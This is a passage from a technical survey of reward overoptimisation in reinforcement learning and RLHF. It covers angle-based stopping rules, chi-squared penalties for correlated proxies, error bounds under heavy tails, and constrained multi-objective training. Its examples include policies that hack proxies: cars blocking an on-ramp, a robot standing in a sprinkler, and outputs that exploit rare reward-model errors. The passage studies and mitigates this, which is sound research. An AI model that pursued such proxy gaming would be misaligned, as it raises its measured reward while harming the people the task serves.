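- 1.43 when training minimised the worst-case regret.

With this measure of error, maximising the worst-case return penalises the policy's largest probability, whichever answer it belongs to. This pushes the policy to spread its probability across answers even when the proxy ranks them correctly. Minimising regret makes more use of the proxy's ranking because it compares the policy with the best alternative under the same possible reward.

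Each of these scores is the peak of a curve, and finding that peak required the separate reward model. Training could go too far under every method, so it was still necessary to decide when to stop, even with a more cautious objective.

### Assuming the wrong angle

If the assumed angle is too large, the rule can give up some true return. If the proxy in the four-action example is in fact perfect, assuming an angle of 15° loses nothing, because training runs to the end. At 20°, the rule stops before the last stretch and gives up 22% of the possible gain. At 40° or more, it stops at the first bend and gives up 44%, though the policy still ends up better than it started.

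If the assumed angle is too small, the rule may allow steps that lower the true return, as it did in the three-action example with a 20° bound. The proxy's curve will not show this drop.

If the real angle exceeds the assumed one by δ, the true return can fall only at a limited rate, though even a slow fall can add up over a long path. Any step that the rule accepts is at most 90° + δ from the true reward's direction, so the true return falls by at most sin δ × ‖MR₀‖ per unit of distance. An error of 5° allows it to fall at up to 9% of the fastest possible rate, and an error of 30° at up to half that rate.

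A cautious designer would therefore assume a large angle, but a larger angle makes the rule much stricter. Each step must achieve at least 34% of the maximum possible proxy gain per unit of distance if the angle is 20°, 71% if it is 45°, and 87% if it is 60°. At 60°, the rule stops optimisation as soon as the path turns more than 30° away from the proxy's direction.

### Does the rule stop too early to be useful?

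A program learning to play Super Mario might be trained on a proxy that gives a point for each move to the right and takes one away for each move to the left. A very different reward might give a point whenever Mario falls into a pit. A program that presses buttons at random rarely reaches a pit, so a little training on the proxy makes falls more common and raises the pit reward too. With more training, Mario learns to jump over the pit, and the pit reward drops. If the rule had to protect every reward that improves at first, it would have to stop before Mario cleared the first obstacle.

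Of those rewards, the rule only has to protect the ones within the assumed angle. Suppose the proxy scores 200 moves and only one leads into a pit. Before projection, the angle between the proxy and the pit reward is about 86°, so a bound of 45° would exclude the pit reward.

A proxy at a smaller angle can still reward falling into the pit. Adding a five-point bonus for falling turns the proxy by only 19°. But Mario can run further after jumping the pit, and the occupancy measure includes those later moves. Under this reward, learning to jump lowers the return only if the extra running is worth less than the points Mario gives up by not falling.

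So the objection is too strong as a general claim. In the experiments, the rule usually caused almost no loss in random environments, but average loss was highest in the cliff environments, which are the most like Mario's pits. Stopping too early is a problem in some environments, and a designer may not know in advance whether theirs is one of them.

### Would the rule work for language models?

There appears to be no published test of the angle rule on a large language model. The experiment with worst-case regret is among the closest, but it used a small model and a different measure of distance. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) tests a related idea, restricting training to a few trusted directions. Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, and its true reward was zero by the second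 pass through the data. Restricting the directions delayed the problem and preserved more of the true reward. Allowing only one direction was the most cautious, but allowing five or ten preserved more true reward. This method does not assume a bound on the angle between two rewards, so we can't infer from its results whether the angle rule would work.

Language-model training may also follow a very different path from steepest ascent, because it adjusts parameters that affect many outputs, using a sample of those outputs. Karwowski and colleagues' experiments therefore can't establish that bends at the faces of a polytope cause overoptimisation in language models. The test for a safe step doesn't depend on that explanation, since Theorem 1 applies to any two policies.

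Calculating the quantities that the rule needs is a greater difficulty. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating occupancy measures by running the policy many times, which they say may take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates, or by solving a system of equations. Their formula for projecting a reward involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every state, which they found took too much computation for large environments. They also designed a method that avoids the inversion, but did not implement it.

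The experiments took about 100 hours on a 64-core machine and another 100 on an 8-core one, for environments with at most about a thousand states. In a language model, the state is the text so far, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens.

Treating a whole answer as a single action simplifies this. *Correlated Proxies* points out that, for chatbots, limiting changes in the occupancy measure is equivalent to limiting changes in the distribution of outputs. A language model can calculate the probability of any answer, so nobody has to track the states in between. But applying the rule also requires the length of the projected proxy, which depends on the proxy's score for every possible answer, including nonsensical ones.

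Even if we could calculate that length, it would probably make the rule useless. Suppose there are a million possible answers, half with a proxy score of 1 and half with −1. The projected proxy then has a length of 1,000. A trained language model gives almost all its probability to a tiny share of the answers, so suppose a training step only moves probability among 100 of them. Such a step can gain at most 10 units of proxy reward per unit of distance, which is 1% of the maximum of 1,000. The rule would reject every such step unless the assumed angle were below about 0.6°.

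The rule is so strict here because the angle depends mostly on the other 999,900 answers. A reward could differ from the proxy on all 100 answers that the model uses and still be only about 1° away from it. Leaving the implausible answers out of the calculation would make the rule less strict, but the angle would then cover only the remaining answers, and training may lead the model to ones that were left out.

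## Does closeness where the agent starts imply closeness where it ends up?

The angle rule assumes that the proxy approximates the true reward. A common objection is that proxies fail because of large errors, not small ones. If the proxy were always within 0.1 of the true reward, for any action in any situation, it would give every policy's average reward per step to within 0.1. The policy with the highest proxy reward would then be within 0.2 of the best possible true reward, and training could run to the end without a stopping rule. Real proxies tend to be accurate in familiar situations and badly wrong in the unfamiliar ones that optimisation leads to.

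*Correlated Proxies* describes a simulated highway where a few self-driving cars mix with human drivers. The true reward is higher when journeys are shorter, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block the on-ramp, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so data on ordinary driving would not have exposed the problem.

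The angle rule can accommodate this objection because the projected angle gives equal weight to every state and action, however rarely they occur. Two rewards that match on ordinary driving but differ on blocked ramps can therefore be far apart, and a correct bound on the angle would allow for the difference. But designers judge a proxy by the behaviour they have seen, and a match there is weak evidence of a small angle, which also depends on behaviour nobody has observed.

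### Closeness on familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* measures closeness where designers can observe it, by comparing the proxy and true rewards on the states and actions visited by a reference policy, such as typical human driving. If their correlation there is r > 0, the proxy is an *r-correlated proxy*. The two rewards can differ by any amount on states and actions that the reference policy never visits.

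Under this definition, reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This threshold is natural because the designers could have kept the reference policy. But it is also lenient, because a training run can pass its turning point and lose most of the true reward it gained without counting as reward hacking.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the proxy return as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The penalty uses the *chi-squared divergence*:

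χ² = (the sum of μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) over all states and actions) − 1.

Here μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the trained policy and the reference policy, each scaled to sum to 1. Chi-squared divergence increases much more than KL divergence when the trained policy makes rare behaviour more common. If some behaviour becomes 1,000 times as common, each unit of its new probability adds 1,000 to the sum for χ², but only log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the sum for KL.

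It also matters that the penalty compares occupancy measures, not just the action chosen in each state. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that always gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy takes similar actions, but the small differences build up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

*Correlated Proxies* tested the penalty in five simulations. In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown. In the tomato simulation, a robot waters plants, and standing in a sprinkler makes every plant look watered. The chatbot simulation uses a small reward model as the proxy and a large one as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs.

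| Simulation | Reference policy | Trained without a penalty | Trained with the χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty was worse than not training at all in every simulation, and the penalty turned each loss into a gain. But these gains came from the best penalty strength, and finding it required the true reward. A designer without access to that reward might do worse.

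### How much improvement does a correlation guarantee?

We can work out the least that a policy must have gained, given r. First put both rewards on a common scale, by subtracting each one's average under the reference policy and dividing by its standard deviation there. The true reward then splits into two parts:

true = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × e.

Under the reference policy, the remainder e is uncorrelated with the proxy and has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

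Now suppose that training has raised the average proxy reward by G standard deviations. The true reward has then risen by r × G, plus √(1 − r²) times the new average of e. Nobody knows e, but its average can only change so much. If we measure distances relative to how often the reference policy does each thing, the policy has moved a distance of √χ². G is the part of this movement in the proxy's direction. By Pythagoras, the part at right angles to the proxy has length √(χ² − G²), and in the worst case e points directly against it. Therefore

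improvement ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²),

measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

This is Theorem 1 of *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Its *max-min* method trains a policy to maximise the right-hand side. *Correlated Proxies* has an earlier bound, (G − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r, which is never higher than the newer one. The newer bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because there is always a reward with the assumed correlation that attains it.

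If the real correlation r is higher than assumed, the guarantee still holds as long as the proxy has risen. A cautious designer would therefore assume a low r.

The theorem also requires that the reference policy has some chance of doing anything the trained policy does, because a correlation measured on the reference policy's behaviour doesn't limit how bad other behaviour could be. Language models usually meet this condition formally, since they give almost every output some tiny probability. But making a rare output much more common can greatly weaken the guarantee. If an answer that the reference policy would give once in a million times appears 1% of the time after training, it adds 100 to χ². With a correlation of 0.9, that alone can reduce the guarantee by about 4.4 standard deviations.

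### Stopping where the guarantee peaks

Both papers use their bounds to design a training objective, but a bound of this kind also yields a stopping rule. The rule is to calculate the guaranteed improvement at regular intervals during training and keep the policy for which it is highest. The calculation requires the proxy, the two policies and r, but not the true reward. The reference policy's guaranteed improvement is zero, so the rule never keeps a policy whose guaranteed improvement is negative.

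In the three-action example, the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and the true rewards are 0, 2 and 1.5. If the reference policy picks each action a third of the time, r equals the cosine of the projected angle, which is 0.72.

| Point on the path | Proxy gain G | Sideways movement √(χ² − G²) | Guaranteed improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path meets the edge | 0.816 | 0 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
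| Proxy optimum | 1.225 | 0.707 | 0.392 | 0.392 |

The guarantee and the true return are both highest where the path meets the edge, which is also where the angle rule stops. The earlier bound from *Correlated Proxies* would guarantee only 0.347 there.

The guarantee matches the actual improvement because only two rankings of policies are possible at this correlation, and the true reward happens to have the worse one. If the true rewards were 0.5, 0 and 2, the correlation would be the same but the improvement at the proxy optimum would be 1.373.

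With equal weights and a single choice, the guarantee is the same worst-case formula that Karwowski and colleagues use in their search over all policies. It can therefore give a different stopping point from the angle rule, as in the earlier example with four actions. Stopping at the peak of the guarantee allows a step that might lower the true return, as long as the step increases the worst-case gain since the start.

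The two approaches diverge completely when the reference policy strongly favours some actions over others. In an example with the same proxy, the reference policy picks A 50% of the time, B 49.8% and C only 0.2%, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −5 respectively. The proxy is right for A and B but badly wrong for C.

The correlation on the reference policy's behaviour is 0.83, higher than in the previous example. Yet the projected angle is 141°, so moving in the proxy's direction lowers the true return. The −5 for C dominates the angle, where C counts as one action in three, but barely affects the correlation, where C has a weight of 0.2%.

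Exactly optimising the proxy with a KL penalty gives each action a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(k × proxy), where k grows as the penalty weakens. The table shows how the policy moves from the reference policy to the proxy optimum as k increases.

| Point on the path | Probabilities of A, B, C | Proxy return | True return | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
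| Start | 0.500, 0.498, 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Guarantee peaks | 0.148, 0.833, 0.019 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Guarantee returns to zero | 0.040, 0.881, 0.079 | 1.04 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Proxy optimum | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | −5 | −9.86 |

Early on, most of the probability that leaves A goes to B, which is a real improvement. As C becomes more common, χ² rises steeply, reaching 499 at the proxy optimum. The guarantee and the true return peak at the same point, when the policy picks C about 2% of the time.

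The match is exact because the true reward is again the worst one possible. True rewards of 0, 1 and 10.4 would make C by far the best action, but their correlation with the proxy would be the same, so the rule has to allow for the worse case.

Max-min training would do better than stopping on this path. It would give A a probability of 0%, B 99.2% and C 0.8%, which guarantees an improvement of 0.83.

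Using a correlation without the χ² term is dangerous. For example, a designer might notice that the correlation of 0.83 is the cosine of 34° and use 34° as the bound in the angle rule. Starting from the same reference policy, steepest ascent would then move all of A's probability to C before the rule stopped it, and the true return would fall from 0.49 to −2.01.

Neither a small angle between two rewards nor a high correlation between them on the model's behaviour implies the other. In the earlier example of a language model that uses only 100 out of a million possible answers, a reward that reversed the proxy on only those 100 would be about 1° away from it, but the correlation between the two on the model's behaviour would be −1.

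The correlation has another weakness in tasks with many steps. Potential shaping can change a reward's correlation with the proxy without changing how the reward ranks policies. The same pair of preferences over policies can therefore have a high or a low r, depending on which rewards represent them.

### The guarantee in five simulations

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* tested max-min training in the same five kinds of simulation. The researchers tried several values of r in each and kept the value whose policy had the best guarantee.

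| Simulation | Assumed r | Guaranteed improvement | True reward of the reference policy | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −268 | −1,004 | −750 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −63 | −12.0 | −11.0 |
| Insulin (true reward in thousands) | 0.9 | −1.7 | −79.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | −1.4 | 5.96 | 8.24 |
| Chatbot | 0.4 | −0.1 | 15.97 | 16.32 |

The true reward rose in all five simulations, but the guarantee was negative each time. A stopping rule based on the guarantee would have kept the reference policy and missed all of the improvement.

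The negative values also show that max-min training did not find the best policy by its own objective, which is to make the guarantee as high as possible. Staying at the reference policy would have scored zero. An intermediate policy might have had a positive guarantee, but the reported results cover only the trained policies.

The researchers also reported results for nine values of r in each simulation except the chatbot. The guarantee was negative in all 36 cases, which means that a loss was possible in each. The trained policy earned less true reward than the reference policy in 23 cases and more in the other 13, so the negative guarantee did not distinguish losses from gains.

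The size of the guarantee was more informative than its sign. In the traffic simulation, the two policies that beat the reference policy had guarantees of −268 and −314, while the other seven had guarantees below −6,000. In the insulin simulation, the three policies that beat the reference had guarantees above −19, and the rest had guarantees below −84. This pattern did not hold in the tomato environment, where a policy with a guarantee of −1.37 earned a true reward of 8.24, while two others with almost the same guarantee earned less than 0.2.

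χ² is also hard to estimate. In complex tasks, nobody can count how often a policy reaches every state, so both papers train a classifier to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and calculate χ² from its output. In the original code for *Correlated Proxies*, the classifier for the traffic simulation hardly improved on guessing. Its loss stayed near its starting value of 1.4, whereas longer training reduced it to below 0.2. A poor classifier makes the two policies look more alike than they are, which lowers the estimate of χ² and makes the guarantee look better than it should.

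Rare behaviour is the hardest to detect and can matter most. In the tomato simulation, the max-min policy spent about 0.001% of its time on states and actions that did not appear in 1,000 sampled runs of the reference policy. The reported guarantee excludes these states and actions, and if the reference policy never visits them, the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Why a small average error is not enough

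Reward models are usually judged by their average error on a sample of outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) describes a simple case in which this is misleading. A language model produces good outputs, with a true reward of 0, and very occasionally bad ones, with a true reward of −1. The proxy scores the good outputs correctly but gives the bad ones a positive score.

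Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad and the proxy gives it a score of 1. The proxy's mean squared error is then only 0.004. Optimisation multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(k), where k again measures the strength of optimisation. When k reaches 6.9, half the outputs are bad, and with stronger optimisation almost all are.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound that explains how this happens:

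regret ≤ (k / 2) × coverage × (the variance of the proxy's error).

Regret here includes the KL penalty, so it is measured against the best policy under the same penalty. *Coverage* is the largest factor by which maximising the proxy, the true reward or a mixture of the two could increase any output's probability, relative to the outputs used to measure the error. In the example, the bad outputs become 500 times as common, so coverage is 500. With the variance of 0.004, this gives an upper bound of 6.9 on regret. The actual regret is 0.9.

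Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a related bound. A policy's proxy return and true return differ by at most √(1 + χ²) times the root mean squared error of the reward model on its training distribution. When half the outputs in the example are bad, this factor is 15.8 and the error is 0.063, so the bound allows a gap of 1.0. The actual gap is also 1.0, because the proxy return is 0.5 and the true return is −0.5. Knowing only the average error and χ² therefore could not have ruled out this outcome.

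In the version for language models, χ² covers the questions as well as the answers. A reward model can become unreliable because users ask about new subjects, even if the policy answers familiar questions exactly as before. Tang and colleagues also note that designers usually can't observe the mean squared error directly, since comparisons between pairs of answers don't reveal the true reward of either.

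A more cautious choice of policy makes coverage less of a problem. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a greedy policy, which maximises the fitted reward, with a pessimistic one, which allows for errors in that reward. The greedy policy's regret depends on how well the data cover every policy that might look best. For the pessimistic policy, the data need only cover the policy that really is best. But the pessimistic policy requires an upper bound on the reward model's error in advance, and a bound that is certain to hold may be too loose to be useful. Designers who cannot justify an angle may find this bound no easier to justify.

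Another option is to keep the reward model accurate for the current policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. The method significantly outperformed the baselines in summarisation and chatbot tasks. Reweighting can make better use of rare examples, but it can't correct errors on outputs missing from the data. For instance, it would change nothing if the data in Dandapanthula and colleagues' example happened to contain no bad outputs.

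Reward models are usually scored by ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs they put in the right order. This score has the same limitation. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmarks often use answers quite different from those of the policy being trained, so a high score may be misleading.

A policy can improve slowly even when the reward model is perfectly accurate. Razin and colleagues prove that progress is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore take far longer to raise the true reward than training with an inaccurate one that separates those answers more clearly. The same reward model may separate the answers of one language model but not those of another, so a stopping point counted in training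 steps may not carry over to a different language model, even when the proxy is unchanged.

### Rare but enormous errors

A limit on KL divergence is the most common way to keep a language model near its reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this works depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. The paper treats the proxy as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and no more true reward than the reference policy.

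For example, suppose that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, for any t above 1. A policy can raise its average proxy reward by about 15 points in either of these ways:

| Errors that the policy seeks out | Their probability before | Their probability after | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
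| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

When the proxy's errors are more extreme, a policy can get the same gain in proxy reward with less KL divergence, because it needs to produce those errors less often. No KL limit above zero can prevent this. If the proxy were normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats would allow a gain of at most 0.024 standard deviations.

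Chi-squared divergence moves in the opposite direction, becoming very large as the policy concentrates on rarer outputs, so a guarantee that uses it would fall sharply. For this kind of failure, at least, the choice between KL and chi-squared divergence is decisive.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed KL penalty would more likely raise both the proxy reward and the KL divergence. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed level, because a policy could then raise its proxy reward by making its errors more extreme instead of more frequent.

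Overoptimisation would not be a lasting problem if the error and the true reward were independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward had no upper limit. Weakening the KL penalty would then raise the true reward without limit.

Independence is essential to that result. Kwa and colleagues consider a true reward that follows a standard normal distribution, and a proxy that is exact except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where it has normally distributed noise with a mean of zero. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive noise, because excellent outputs have no noise to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues say the average true reward approaches 0 as the proxy score increases. The limit should be 1, since outputs at the top of the noisy range need the least noise to reach a high score, but they are right that the true reward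 does not keep rising.

Two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, were tested for heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were roughly normally distributed. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify, but random strings are a less realistic starting point. The tests also included a search for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from the starting model by about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02, so this would be a very inefficient way to exploit the reward model.

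This is evidence against catastrophic errors in those two models, although no search could cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Light-tailed scores also do not rule out ordinary overoptimisation. The gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments rose and then fell, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the outputs the proxy overrated most were also worse, so the errors were not independent of the true reward.

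## How can training hold each part of a reward at its own turning point?

The bounds so far treat the proxy as a single reward. Designers often add up several scores instead, such as one for safety and one for helpfulness. Moskovitz and colleagues adjust the weights during training so that each score reaches its own turning point and stays there.

### Why one stopping time is not enough

In their experiment, a language model learns to write the next line of an everyday conversation. Two proxy scores compare its reply with the line a person actually wrote:

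- The *METEOR score* measures how closely the wording matches, counting synonyms as well as identical words.
- The *intent score* is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise. An average of 0.48 means that 48% of the replies match.

The usual approach is to train on a weighted sum of the scores, with fixed weights. Moskovitz and colleagues used turning points of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Suppose intent reaches 0.48 after 40,000 steps, when METEOR is only 0.19, and METEOR reaches 0.23 after 90,000 steps, when intent has climbed to 0.54. Stopping at 40,000 steps gives up useful gains in METEOR, stopping at 90,000 overoptimises intent, and stopping in between does some of both.

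Different weights might bring both scores to their turning points at the same time, but finding those weights takes trial runs. The weights would also be right for only one length of training, because both scores keep rising past their turning points.

A limit on the total doesn't solve the problem either. Ordinary training in the experiment gave METEOR a weight of 0.5 and intent a weight of 1, so the total is 0.595 when both scores are at their turning points. A METEOR score of 0.15 and an intent score of 0.52 give the same total, with METEOR well short of its turning point and intent past its own.

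### Turning points as thresholds

After estimating the turning points from an independent evaluation, Moskovitz and colleagues use them as thresholds in a constrained problem:

maximise J₀(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for every component i.

Here Jᵢ is the policy's average score on component i, and θᵢ is that component's threshold. The main objective, J₀, is the negative of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The goal of training is therefore to reach both thresholds while staying as close as possible to the reference policy. Without the thresholds, the best policy would be the reference policy itself.

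The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier μᵢ, which can't be negative, and combine everything into one function, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, μ) = J₀(π) + the sum over i of μᵢ × (Jᵢ(π) − θᵢ).

Training changes the policy to increase L and changes the multipliers to decrease it. The thresholds don't depend on the policy, so the first part is ordinary reinforcement learning on a weighted reward, with the multipliers as the weights. For the second part, each multiplier moves in proportion to the gap between the threshold and the current score:

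μᵢ ← max(0, μᵢ + step size × (θᵢ − Jᵢ)).

Suppose the multiplier on intent starts at 0.30 and the step size is 5. The average intent score is 0.40 at the first update and 0.52 at the second.

| Intent score | Threshold minus score | Change in multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.08 | +0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.52 | −0.04 | −0.20 | 0.50 |

With a multiplier of 0.70, a reply that matches the person's intent earns 0.70 more reward than one that doesn't, which pushes the score up. If the score then stays at 0.52, the multiplier falls to 0.30, 0.10 and finally 0, at which point intent no longer affects the reward.

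When the score is 0.48, the multiplier stops changing. It usually settles above zero because, without some reward for matching intent, the KL term would pull the model back towards its original behaviour.

Many RLHF set-ups adjust their KL penalty in a similar way, raising it when the divergence exceeds a target and lowering it otherwise. More recent work combines multipliers with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a version that uses the update rule above with a separate target for each reward. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward add up to 1.

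Moskovitz and colleagues also limit the weights, because noisy scores can make the multipliers unstable. They pass each multiplier through a function that keeps the resulting weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. With N components, the weight on staying close to the reference policy is N minus the sum of the wᵢ. If the weights on METEOR and intent are 0.9 and 0.6, the weight on staying close is 0.5. If both scores stay below their thresholds for a long time, both weights approach 1, so almost nothing keeps the policy near the reference.

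### Floor, cap or exact target

The constraint above sets a minimum for each score. Moskovitz and colleagues compare it with one that sets a maximum and one that sets an exact target. All three versions use PPO to update the policy.

| Version | What training maximises | Constraint on each score | Effect when intent is 0.40 | Effect when intent is 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (μ-PPO) | Closeness to the reference policy | At least the threshold | Weight on intent rises | Weight falls, but not below zero |
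| Exact target (ξ-PPO) | Closeness to the reference policy | Equal to the threshold | Weight on intent rises | Weight falls and can become negative |
| Cap (All-PPO) | Weighted sum of the scores | At most the threshold | Penalty on intent falls, but not below zero | Penalty on intent rises |

A floor can let a score overshoot its threshold. It can lower the weight on intent only to zero, and training that raises METEOR may still raise intent after that. In the experiment, intent kept rising past its threshold under the floor.

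An exact target can push the score back down. If intent stayed at 0.52 in the earlier example, the multiplier would continue from 0.10 to −0.10 and then −0.30. At −0.30, a matching reply would earn 0.30 less than one that didn't match, so training would make the model match the person's intent less often, even though matching is usually good. This makes sense only if a score above 0.48 indicates worse replies overall.

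The cap is the most literal version of "raise each score until it stops being useful", but it did worst of the three. Moskovitz and colleagues think the reason is instability, which is common when an objective and its constraints conflict. Under the cap, the objective pushes up the same scores that the constraints hold down.

They also tested PPO-SAT, a method without multipliers that penalises the squared distance between each score and its threshold. It still needs fixed weights, so the original problem remains. If it applies the penalty to each reply separately, the model would also be penalised less for never matching the intent. A reply's intent score can only be 0 or 1, so with a threshold of 0.48 the penalty is 0.27 for a match and 0.23 for a mismatch. The multipliers avoid this flaw because they respond to the average score over many replies.

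### What the experiment found

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, on about 35,000 lines from DailyDialog, a collection of written dialogues. They trained for 128,000 steps and repeated each run with five random seeds.

The "true" score in this experiment was an average of six automatic text metrics. Three of them (BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2) measure overlap with the person's wording, and the first two are versions of the same metric. The other three measure variety and length, including the length of the longest reply. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these metrics so that pushing either proxy too far would lower the average, and they say they were not trying to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether the method helps when overoptimisation occurs, but not how often overoptimisation occurs with real rewards.

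The floor and the exact target both had higher evaluation scores than ordinary PPO, PPO-SAT and the cap. The exact target ended training slightly ahead of the floor. To make the comparison fair, Moskovitz and colleagues used ten runs to choose the fixed weights for PPO and another ten for PPO-SAT, the same number they used to find the turning points.

They also trained ordinary PPO and the exact-target version for three times as long, with three seeds each, and the exact-target version was more stable. This supports the argument that fixed weights suit only one length of training, though the test didn't include the floor or the cap.

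Moving both thresholds by 10% made the results worse in either direction:

- With thresholds of about 0.21 and 0.43, the evaluation score rose faster at first. The model reached the easier thresholds early, and training could then start moving it back towards the reference policy. But the score levelled off at a lower value.
- With thresholds of about 0.25 and 0.53, training largely ignored the KL term and pushed the proxies past the point where they were useful.

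So the method needs fairly accurate turning points, at least in this experiment. The experiment also used the same evaluation score to choose the thresholds and to judge the results, which favours the method.

The replies were often poor under every method. In one example, a doctor offers to examine a patient with a sore throat and a headache. The exact-target model's reply asks whether the patient has a fever, while the ordinary PPO model's reply says that the patient is always so busy. In another, someone has failed to get into the university they wanted. The human-written reply offers sympathy, while the exact-target model's reply is "What did you do?"

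### Turning points that depend on each other

The turning point of one score can depend on the value of another. Moskovitz and colleagues first trained on METEOR alone and on intent alone, and noted where the evaluation score peaked in each case. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both proxies. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two found separately.

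A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let x and y be the amounts by which training has raised two scores, and suppose that

true reward = 2x + 2y − x² − y² − xy.

If training raises only x, the true reward peaks at 1 when x = 1. By symmetry, the turning point for y is also 1. But if training raises both scores to 1, the true reward is still only 1, so raising the second score adds nothing. The joint peak is at x = y = 2/3, where the true reward is 1.33.

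The −xy term makes the two scores partial substitutes, as they might be if both rewarded the same kind of wording. Raising one score reduces how much the other can add, so the joint turning points are lower than the separate ones. If the term were +xy, each score would make the other more useful, and the joint turning points would be higher, at x = y = 2.

In the experiment, the exact-target version did better with joint turning points than with separate ones. This is a practical difficulty for rewards with many components, because adding or replacing one can shift the turning points of all the others. Designers therefore can't measure each score once and reuse its threshold.

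### Multipliers that keep swinging

A multiplier adjusts to the current score, but its effect on the score is delayed. When the intent score reaches 0.48, the multiplier may still be high from when intent was too low. The score then overshoots, the multiplier falls too far, and the cycle repeats.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a standard example to show that such cycles need not die out. In its simplest form, the policy is one number x, the multiplier is one number y, and the function to balance is x × y. The solution is x = y = 0. Each step, with step size a, changes both numbers at once:

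x ← x + a × y,  y ← y − a × x.

Each step multiplies x² + y² by exactly 1 + a², so the pair circles the solution and moves slowly away from it. With a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, or 64% over 100 steps. Smaller steps slow this down but don't reverse it. In RLHF, the KL term damps this motion, but Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't generally guarantee that the final policy settles.

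The guarantees that Moskovitz and colleagues cite apply to averages over the whole training run. If training could adjust the occupancy measure directly, the average of the occupancy measures it passed through would approach the solution. For more realistic policies, they cite a result that the average constraint violation shrinks in proportion to 1/K^(1/4) after K updates, so halving it takes 16 times as many updates.

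An average can satisfy a constraint that no individual policy satisfies. If the intent score alternates between 0.40 and 0.56, its average is 0.48, but every policy is either undertrained or overoptimised. Developers normally deploy the last policy, so they would get one or the other. Averaging a neural network's parameters doesn't produce the average policy. Developers could store many versions of the model and pick one at random for each conversation, but then about half the conversations would use an overoptimised model.

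Moskovitz and colleagues report that the swings are worst when a threshold is in the middle of a score's range. This is a problem for the method, because a turning point is by definition a value that training can exceed. They illustrate the swings with a run labelled as the cap version, but its multipliers become negative, which their listed settings allow only for the exact target. The swings may therefore affect the exact-target version as well.

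Multipliers do not always oscillate. In a language-model run from *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), the multiplier on a harmfulness constraint rose while the model exceeded the limit and fell once the model was below it. Doubling the maximum allowed multiplier from 5 to 10 did not change the final harmlessness or helpfulness score.

### Anticipating the next step

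Li and colleagues reduce the swings by making each update anticipate the next one. Their language-model version replaces the latest gap g with

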